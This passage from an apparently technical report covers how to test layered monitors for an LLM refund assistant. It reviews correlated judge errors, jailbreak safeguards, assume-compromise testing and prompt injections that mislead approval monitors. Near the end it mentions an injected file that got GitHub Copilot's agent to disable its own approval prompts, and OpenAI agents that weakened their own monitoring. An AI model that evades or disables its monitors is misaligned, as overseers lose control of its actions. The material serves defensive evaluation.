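*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. About half of these shared mistakes were false verdicts of "contradiction", an error that a groundedness judge could also make.

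*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth only 3.51 independent votes even when they all agreed. Choosing different models helped a little. Error correlations averaged 0.24 across different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training.

These votes measure something different from Yang's layer results, which show how often all the monitors miss the same bad case. Both give the insurer reason to get a good rule layer before paying for a third and fourth judge.

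The judge may also share mistakes with the generator. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with 39 models that answered difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The paper's similarity measure is the extent to which two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, minus the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, a correction similar to Cohen's kappa.

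Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and a weaker link of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team allowed for the models' real accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

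*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this can happen. If the judge and the other model hold the same false belief, the judge marks the wrong answer as right, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. At the insurer, the generator and judge could agree on a false answer if both assume every policy has a 30-day refund period. But the insurer's judge has the policy wording and may notice the mistake, so the exam results probably overstate the problem for groundedness checks.

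Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Errors overlapped more in the more accurate bands. The models are now old and the tests were multiple-choice, so the trend may not carry over directly to current judges. But it gives reason to doubt that better models will make the layers of a stack more independent. An upgrade can lower each judge's miss rate while making the judges more likely to miss the same things, so the joint miss rate may improve much less than expected.

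### Seven safeguards on two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards fail together under attack. They added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, two open models from 2023: a guard classifier, two probes on the model's activations, two simple text filters, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that compares the model's answers across altered copies of a request. They then used automated attacks to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

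Their paper separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability** is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker can word each request differently for each safeguard.
- **Shared misses** are the texts that get past both safeguards unchanged. Only this quantity belongs in the joint miss formula.
- **The residual of the assembled stack** is what gets through when the attacker faces all the layers at once.

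At the insurer, the same false story might get past the guard classifier in a short email and past the judge in a long one. That counts as a shared vulnerability, even if neither email would get past both.

On Vicuna, pairs of safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's results cannot show that the safeguards caused this overlap. The correlations for shared vulnerability were 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the guard classifier. When the same attack was run several times on the model with no safeguards, the runs also succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62 between any two runs. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise.

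The test for shared misses also gave a misleading result. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 on 800 attack texts because neither blocked any of them. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model. Without that comparison, an engineer could mistake two filters that block nothing for two working filters that miss the same attacks.

The guard classifier, seemingly the one strong layer, greatly reduced the success rate of one kind of attack but barely reduced that of another. The first attack succeeded 74% of the time against unprotected Vicuna and 3% of the time with the guard. The second, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time with the guard. A miss rate, and any correlation calculated from it, therefore holds only for the kind of attack tested.

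Combining separate measurements also made the whole stack look safer than it was. Estimated from the records of separate attacks on the six safeguards other than the guard, 47% of the harmful requests would get past all six. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% did. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and each pair let through at least as large a share of the requests as its stronger member did alone.

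The estimate for false alarms was further off. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests drew a refusal from at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The insurer's monitors mostly block or pass text without altering it, so they should interact less. But its masking service and its retries after a failed groundedness check change what later monitors read, and either could produce similar unexpected results.

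The study covers two small models and single-message jailbreaks, and an automated grader labeled most of the outcomes. Its percentages probably don't apply to current products, but the case for testing the assembled system doesn't depend on them.

### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Software engineers faced this problem decades before LLMs. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

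Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines the same question with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that voting among five programs in the 12-model study achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have given.

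Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, which Ghanem applies to AI systems that check each other. Some cases are hard for everybody, so even components that have nothing in common will tend to fail on them together. Littlewood and Miller later showed that components built by deliberately different methods can do better than independence, if what is hard for one is easy for another. An illustrative example from the insurer shows both effects:

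| Kind of bad refund request | Share of cases | Judge A misses | Judge B misses | Rule layer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A false but convincing story | 10% | 82% | 82% | 2% |
| A payment type the rules don't cover | 10% | 2% | 2% | 82% |

Each monitor misses 10% overall, so any two would miss 1% together if their errors were independent overall. If errors are independent only within each row, the two judges miss 6.8% together, an error correlation of 0.64, because both do poorly on convincing stories. Under the same assumption, Judge A and the rule layer miss only 0.36% together, because they do poorly on different requests.

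The table doesn't show why both judges miss convincing stories, because two possible causes would produce the same joint misses. The request may contain too little information for anyone to spot the lie, in which case the insurer needs better records. Or both models may have learned from similar text to treat fluent writing as credible, in which case a different kind of monitor would catch the lie.

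Separating shared blind spots from case difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the monitors under test. Yang scored each case by how many of the other monitors missed it. With reviews counted as catches, difficulty explained 54% of the judges' excess joint misses when the score came from the other two judges, but only 32% when it also included the rule layer. Neither figure is reliable, because a blind spot shared by all the judges would look like difficulty in a score based on judges. Adding the rule layer doesn't solve this, since its misses reveal little about what a judge finds hard.

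Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2. Goel and colleagues found that errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why capable models err alike. These findings are compatible, because difficulty could explain much of the overlap at any one time without explaining its growth.

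The insurer can get a partial answer by giving the requests that both monitors missed to staff who don't know the correct labels. If the staff are also fooled or disagree, the policy may be unclear or the records incomplete. Ron and colleagues similarly traced many of the shared failures in their experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the staff spot the problem at once, the monitors probably share a weakness, and the insurer should look for a check that works differently.

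### A measurement procedure

1. **Collect the cases.** The engineers gather bad requests from past incidents, realistic ones that staff have written, and drafts in which the generator made its own mistakes. They leave out anything they used to write rules or set thresholds, and record the type of each case so that a new product or payment method doesn't vanish into an average. They also need ordinary requests to measure false alarms.

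2. **Label them first.** Two members of staff label each case before any monitor runs. Their notes must not reach the monitors. In one of Yang's tests, a judge missed five bad actions when it received only the action and none when it also received a human description of it, because the descriptions partly gave away the answer.

3. **Run every monitor on every case.** In normal operation, a blocked request never reaches the later monitors, so the live logs cannot show whether those monitors would have missed it. The engineers save each verdict, including "send to review", and the exact model version that produced it.

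4. **Count the joint misses.** Suppose the insurer tests 600 bad requests, with these illustrative results:

| | Judge catches | Judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 480 | 30 | 510 |
| Classifier misses | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 540 | 60 | 600 |

The judge misses 10% of bad requests and the classifier misses 15%, so if they failed independently, both would miss 9 requests. They actually both missed 30, or 5%, which gives ρ ≈ 0.33 and about 1.4 equivalent layers. Based on the same table, removing the classifier would let through 30 more bad requests, and removing the judge would let through 60 more.

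5. **Add an interval.** With 30 joint misses in 600, the 95% interval is roughly 3.5% to 7%. If there are no joint misses at all, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so 600 clean results still allow a rate of 0.5%. The engineers should calculate an interval for each type of case, even though some will be wide. A wide interval for pet cover is a reason to collect more pet claims.

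6. **Compare the judge with the generator.** Ghanem suggests dividing the judge's miss rate on the generator's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. If the judge misses 24% of the first group and 12% of the second, the ratio is 2, and the two models may share blind spots. Invented errors would inflate the ratio because they are often easier to detect, so the second group should consist of natural mistakes by a different model or by staff.

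7. **Test the assembled system.** The engineers send the same bad and ordinary requests through the live sequence of masking, screening, generation and checks, with payments disabled. If more bad requests get through than the table predicts, or more ordinary ones fail, they should look for a layer that changes what the next one reads.

8. **Repeat after each model update.** The operator may not know that an update has happened. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and received an older one for 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign was the model name recorded with each reply. Miss rates can move a long way between versions. One version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 bad actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 good ones, while another missed 21 and raised 76, though the two tests also delivered the prompts differently. The engineers should therefore check the version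 on every call, rerun the full test whenever it changes, and run a small fixed set of cases each week in case the supplier changes something without renaming the model.

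## Testing the monitors with the main model assumed compromised

The insurer's engineers could test their monitors by attacking the whole assistant and counting the bad refunds that go out. The result would combine two rates. If g is the share of attacks that lead the generator to propose a harmful action, and m is the share of those actions that the monitors miss, then

attack success = g × m

Suppose 3% of attacks make the generator produce a harmful action, about the rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, and the monitors miss 40% of those actions (an illustrative figure). When the generator and monitors are tested together, only 1.2% of attacks succeed. But once an attacker controls the generator, every attack produces a harmful action and 40% succeed. The combined test also includes few harmful actions for the monitors to catch, only about nine in 300 attacks.

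Assuming the generator is compromised means setting g to 1. The engineers leave the generator out, write the harmful tool calls it might propose, and submit them directly to the monitors. One call might send the £84 to a stranger's account, another might ask for £840, and a third might refund the same policy twice. The engineers count the calls that would have gone through. The same cases can represent an injected instruction, a backdoor or an honest mistake, because the test doesn't depend on why the generator would propose a call.

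### Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) calls this method assume-compromise evaluation and applies it to an open-source agent that handles files, runs commands and sends requests from a user's computer. Fokou had first tried attacking through the model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, with or without monitors, so those runs did not test the monitors. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual test.

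The agent's monitors apply fixed rules first, then a pattern matcher and a small injection classifier, either of which can block an action. An LLM judges unclear cases from the action and its contents alone, and can refer them to a person. Fokou submitted 280 harmful actions in nine categories, including disguised commands, attacks spread over several steps and attempts to disable the monitors, as well as 50 actions from ordinary development work.

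| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The settings differ in how they use the injection classifier. By default, the classifier skips seven kinds of action, such as writing files and sending email, because it raises too many false alarms on them. The LLM judges those actions instead. At the strictest setting, the classifier checks every action, and it caused 14 of the 18 false alarms. It was trained on prompts, not agents' actions. The three attacks that got through at the default setting were ambiguous actions that the LLM judged harmless. The LLM could not see the conversation, which protects it from manipulation but makes ambiguous actions harder to judge.

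The 98.9% measures how well the rules cover the attacks Fokou thought of, not how many new attacks the monitors would stop. Fokou wrote both the monitors and the test cases. After early runs exposed gaps in the rules, Fokou added new rules and 17 more attack patterns before arriving at the reported scores. Yang's rule layer, for comparison, did far worse on subjects its rules were not written for.

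The cases are also fixed, whereas a compromised generator could reword a refused request and try again. Fifty ordinary actions are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since even with none blocked, the true rate could still be about 6%. The insurer's customers also do not behave like software developers. The insurer should therefore copy the method but write its own cases.

### Twelve monitors and three records

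A compromised generator can also argue for its proposals. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this with an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice and attaches a free-text justification. Monitors check the account and the amount against one of three independent records: the emailed invoice, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal.

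Four small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) each ran as three monitors, one per source, for a total of twelve. Each monitor read the user's request, the proposed payment, the justification and its assigned source, then approved or rejected the payment. An attacker could plant text in the justification, which all twelve monitors read, or tamper with a source, which only four read.

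Some attacks aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct payment blocked. Testing both matters because a system that blocked every payment would prevent all fraud but would be useless for making payments. Zanolini counted an attack as reliable against a monitor if it produced the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

Zanolini pre-registered both main studies, fixing the hypotheses and pass criteria before querying any model. The pilot used 2,200 test items, and its main hypothesis failed. Zanolini had used a single list of every group of monitors that an attack fooled, and two of those groups together covered all twelve monitors. Under the standard theory of distributed systems, no approval rule can be both safe and usable when this happens.

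However, the attacks had misled both groups into blocking correct payments, and neither group had approved a fraud. Zanolini therefore separated the two directions, wrote new hypotheses and tested them in a confirmation study with 6,560 new items. This was right, because an explanation found by looking at the data needs fresh data to support it.

In the confirmation study, every attack that reliably got frauds approved manipulated a source and fooled only the readers of that source. No text in the justification got its target to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds Zanolini used to develop it. Readers of a manipulated source were much more vulnerable, even when the attack only added a false claim and kept the original details. In the pilot, one such claim fooled the Llama and Qwen readers nearly half the time.

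Attacks that blocked correct payments transferred between models much more widely. Zanolini wrote 38 notes for the justification, each aimed at one or two of the models. Regardless of the intended target, all 38 led Ministral to reject at least half of the correct payments, 17 did the same to Qwen and 9 to Llama. The counts differed because some models obeyed instructions planted in their data more readily than others. A single note could fool eight to ten monitors across all three sources.

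As a control, Zanolini hid the justification from copies of the twelve monitors and repeated the attacks on 1,480 items. No attack reliably fooled any monitor, and the error rate under every blocking note fell to within five percentage points of the rate without an attack. Some drop was inevitable because hiding the field removes the text that carried the attack, but the result confirms that the attacks worked through the justification and that an operator can prevent this by leaving out that field. It also supports Anthropic's decision to strip the agent's explanations from what auto mode's classifier reads.

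### Larger models

Zanolini later ran 340 of the pilot's items on larger models, without pre-registering this part. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together gave 2,040 verdicts and were wrong only when their own source contained forged details. Gemini 4 Argon did the same, except that it once blocked a correct payment because of a planted notice. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model far larger than the original four, blocked 45% of the correct payments targeted by notes in the justification. A large model can therefore be as easy to mislead as a small one, so an operator needs to test for this before choosing a judge.

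Those attacks came from the study of small models, so Zanolini also had other models write texts aimed at Opus. Opus approved no frauds in 640 verdicts and blocked a correct payment in 11 of 640. All 11 involved an invoice that looked as if someone had tampered with it. In a follow-up, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments whose evidence showed similar signs of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. The search for texts that would mislead Opus cost only about $76, so a determined attacker might do better.

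The prompt may also have helped. It had the monitors compare the payment with the source field by field, which Zanolini thinks plausibly explains why the small models resisted attempts to persuade them to approve fraud. A judge asked a looser question, such as whether a refund seems reasonable, may be easier to persuade.

### The two-source rule on a refund

Zanolini's results suggest counting the sources behind the approvals instead of the approvals themselves. Under the two-source rule, a payment goes ahead only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources between them.

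Suppose the insurer checks the £84 refund against three records that each show the amount and the card. Fixed code reads the billing record and the card processor's record of the original payment. A model without tools reads the travel agent's invoice and receives neither the conversation nor the generator's explanation.

| Situation | Billing record (code) | Card processor (code) | Agent's invoice (model) | Result |
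|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | Approves | Approves | Approves | Paid |
| Refund to a stranger, with a forged invoice | Rejects | Rejects | Approves | Held |
| Correct refund, with a note that misleads the model | Approves | Approves | Rejects | Paid |
| Correct refund, with an error in the billing record | Rejects | Approves | Approves | Paid |
| Refund to a stranger, with a forged invoice and billing record | Approves | Rejects | Approves | Paid wrongly |

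The second row shows why counting votes can fail. If the insurer had three models reading the invoice, the forgery would pass a majority vote three to two. Under the two-source rule, those three approvals still count as one source. The last row shows that an attacker who corrupts two sources can defeat the rule.

In the confirmation study, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to the more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments. These figures include payments under attack, so they are not ordinary false alarm rates. The two-source rule's advantage over the best vote-counting rule fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points when the attacks targeted a model that had played no part in setting up the rules. In three of the four tests on such attacks,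 it was below the five points Zanolini had set as the smallest useful gain.

Zanolini then picked the attacks that would most damage each rule. Under these attacks, the two-source rule blocked 10% of correct payments and the weighted vote blocked 60%, but neither approved a fraud. The 0.1% of frauds that got through in the main comparison needed only one mistaken approval from outside the forged source. Requiring two such approvals stopped them all, but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. For an £84 refund, the simpler rule is better.

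The rule works only if the sources are independent. If the insurer's billing system copies its card details from the processor every night, a false entry at the processor will appear in both, so they count as one source. The rule also checks only facts. Zanolini assumes that the request is legitimate, so the refund gate must still check that the customer asked for a refund and is entitled to one. The study used synthetic supplier payments. Zanolini expects the approach to carry over to refunds but did not test this.

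### The failed worst-case test

The confirmation study also asked whether any approval rule over the twelve monitors could withstand every attack in the study. Let M be the set of all monitors. Let A be any group that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any group that one attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. A rule that is both safe and usable exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M for every choice of A and R

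After a blocking attack, only the monitors outside R still approve. The rule has to accept their approval for the correct payment to go through. But if those monitors all belong to A, a forged source could produce the same approvals for a fraudulent payment. The payment software can't distinguish the two cases, so no rule can allow the correct payment and block the fraudulent one.

One note broke this condition. It fooled ten of the twelve monitors into blocking, and the two that still approved, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice. The worst-case claim for the twelve models was therefore a negative result under the criteria Zanolini had fixed beforehand.

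A second pre-registered test added a thirteenth monitor, a rule layer that compares the payment with the vendor record. It contains no language model, so persuasive wording cannot affect its decision. Under the same attack, the rule layer and the two invoice readers approved the payment, which brought the count to two sources. With the rule layer, the condition held for all measured attacks, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

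A rule layer can still fail if someone forges the record it reads. An operator needs 2b + 1 rule layers, each reading an independent record, to ensure that correct payments go through when an attacker forges b records and misleads every model. A single forgery therefore requires three layers, and the insurer's design has two. An attacker who forges one record and misleads the model could delay an honest refund until staff review it, which is much less serious than paying a false one.

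Zanolini concedes that three rule layers would be enough, without models, if every source were a structured record. The travel agent's invoice needs a model because it arrives as an email with no fixed format.

### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

Another way to protect the refund is to take the tool away before anything can misuse it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that this can prevent an injection from causing new leaks, whatever the attacker writes and however readily the model obeys. Isabelle, a proof-checking program, verified the result.

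The proof concerns agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted text. When such an agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes its access to every tool that an injected instruction could call.

Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent leaks a user's secret if an attacker who sends the same text each time can tell two values of the secret apart from the outgoing messages. The agent is secure if the reference agent could also reveal every such difference. Under this definition, an assistant may share what its task requires, such as a user's free times in reply to a meeting request.

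After the untrusted read, every injected call is for a tool the agent no longer has. The monitor silently denies the call, so the attacker receives only what the reference agent would also have sent.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan in advance. An assistant that chooses each step after reading the last result is outside the proof.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through a trusted monitor.
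- Each injected instruction causes a single call, on a schedule that does not depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's answers.
- The attacker can see the content and order of outgoing messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

This protection also blocks legitimate tasks. If the insurer's assistant loses its refund tool whenever it opens an attachment, it cannot pay the customer who attached her travel agent's email. Dongol's criterion does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that denied every call would count as secure under this criterion, so the insurer has to measure separately how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

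The timing of the withdrawal also matters, because an injected call can go out if the plan withdraws the tool one step after opening the email. The plan can safely restore the tool in a fresh session that contains none of the email's text. The insurer could therefore have one session read the attachment and another propose the refund from the billing record.

Saved notes can undermine this arrangement. If the first session saves a summary of the email to the assistant's long-term memory, a planted instruction may return weeks later looking like the assistant's own note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a defence that labels each item with its source and keeps the label through every summary. An action based on untrusted text then needs either support from two independent trusted sources or fresh authorisation from the user for that exact action.

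A program checked Louck's rule in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory items and at most two sessions. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right. A simpler option for the insurer is to prevent the assistant from saving notes from attachments.

### From leaks to payments

An agent can issue an unwanted refund without revealing a secret, so the first proof does not cover that case. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the result to actions. The agent passes if every sequence of actions an attacker can cause is one that the reference agent would also perform for the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text.

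In one of Dongol's cases, taken from AgentDojo's banking tasks, a bill contains an instruction to make an extra payment to the attacker. The reference agent pays at most once for this task, so a second payment is a violation. Withdrawing the payment tool before the agent reads the bill prevents the second payment but also stops the agent from paying the legitimate bill.

A list of permitted payees blocks far fewer payments and stops injected payments to any account not on the list. It does not stop an injected second payment to a listed company. The insurer's rule layer already limits refunds to the card used to pay, but it also needs a rule that allows only one refund per policy.

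Another way to keep the service working is to have fixed code make a comparison instead of the model. Dongol replayed recorded answers from an online game in which models guarded accounts with secret access codes. A single input got the models guarding 43 selected accounts to let the attacker in. When code compared the input with the access code instead, it rejected that input and still admitted anyone who gave the right code. Likewise, the insurer should have code, not a model, check a customer's identity before the assistant discusses her policy.

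These proofs do not protect against false information. If the plan is to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice, an injection that changes the account does not count as a violation, because an invoice with that account in the usual place would have had the same effect. Under Dongol's criterion, this is a weakness of the plan, and the insurer has to fix it by checking the account against other records, as the two-source rule does.

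### The answer for each kind of compromise

The evidence is strongest for cases where someone has manipulated the generator through its input. Fixed code that compares an action with independent records stays reliable unless someone forges the records. A model that checks the same facts can also resist false approvals, but forged records will still fool it, and some models are easily misled into blocking correct payments. Hiding the generator's explanation from the checking model removes much of that risk.

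This evidence covers payments and other tool calls. It doesn't show how well a judge, which has to read the generator's text, would do against a compromised generator. The insurer should therefore trust its refund check more than its check on statements about cover.

A generator made untrustworthy by training or tampering could propose the same harmful calls, so the same tests apply. A monitor that never reads the generator's reasons needs no information about its motives. However, such a generator might learn over months which refunds pass and propose only those. Zanolini's closest test to this was much weaker. A model with 7 billion weights rewrote one text field 30 times, using the approval rule's decisions as feedback, and changed no outcomes. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a leading model with more time would do.

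Dongol's proofs also help less here. They cover a model that departs from the plan because it obeys text it has read, and they assume it does its planned work, such as summarising an email, honestly. A backdoored generator could write a false summary, or misuse the refund tool before it reads any untrusted text. Checks on the refund itself still apply in both cases.

If the generator can change its monitors, none of the accuracy figures apply. Zanolini excludes a compromised payment gateway, and Dongol assumes a trusted monitor. Fokou's monitors blocked all 26 actions aimed at the monitors. But Fokou warns that all the protection depends on one trusted program and fails if someone alters that program.

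Dongol describes a real case in which text in a source file instructed GitHub Copilot's agent to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. The agent could write to the settings file that controlled the prompts. Denying it that access would have removed the weakness, which better detection of bad commands would not have done. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring did so without an attacker, so the insurer should deny its generator write access to the settings that control its monitoring, even if it fully trusts the generator.

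Each time Fokou's agent starts, before any conversation begins, it tests its own isolation by trying several things it should be unable to do, such as reading a protected file or reaching the monitors' process. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. The insurer could add a similar test to its own assistant as a simple safeguard against configuration mistakes.

### A test plan for the insurer

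The engineers run these tests on a copy of the live system with real payments disabled. The numbers are illustrative, and an insurer that pays larger refunds should use stricter ones.

| Test | What the engineers submit | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 600 bad refunds: wrong accounts, wrong amounts, duplicates, late cancellations and refunds nobody requested | None paid |
| Ordinary calls | 400 correct refunds from past records | At most 4 held |
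| One false record | 100 bad and 100 correct refunds for each source, with false details in that source | No bad refund paid, and at most 2 correct ones held per source |
| Persuasive text | Bad and correct refunds with explanations and attachments written to mislead the monitors | No bad refund paid, and at most 1 percentage point more correct refunds held than without the text |
| Missing verdicts | Refunds with each monitor switched off or delayed in turn | None paid without approvals from two sources and a check of the customer's request |
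| Withdrawn tools | Calls to every withdrawn tool after the assistant opens an attachment | All denied until a fresh session, with at least 95% of ordinary customer tasks still completed |
| Access to the monitors | Attempts to change thresholds, instructions, logs and alert lists, using the generator's credentials | All denied and recorded, with an alert to the person on duty within ten minutes |

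People who did not build the monitors should write the harmful calls and the persuasive text. When writing the persuasive text, they should see each verdict and be able to try again, because a real attacker may have the same chance. The insurer should record how many hours they spent, since finding no failures in two hours is much weaker evidence than finding none in two hundred.

Even a test with no misses leaves some uncertainty about the miss rate, especially for the rarer types of bad refund. If only 20 of the 600 harmful calls are duplicate refunds, stopping all 20 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% on duplicates.

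When a test fails, the engineers fix the fault and add the case to a permanent set that they rerun after every change. They need new cases for the next official score, or they will repeat the problem with Fokou's 98.9%. They should rerun the whole plan whenever the insurer changes a model, a prompt, a record system or the assistant's permissions.

The response should depend on the failure. If the monitors hold 6 correct refunds instead of 4, staff can handle the extra work while the engineers adjust a threshold. If the generator's credentials can change a monitor's settings, the insurer should suspend automatic refunds that day, because the other test results apply only to the monitors as the engineers installed them.
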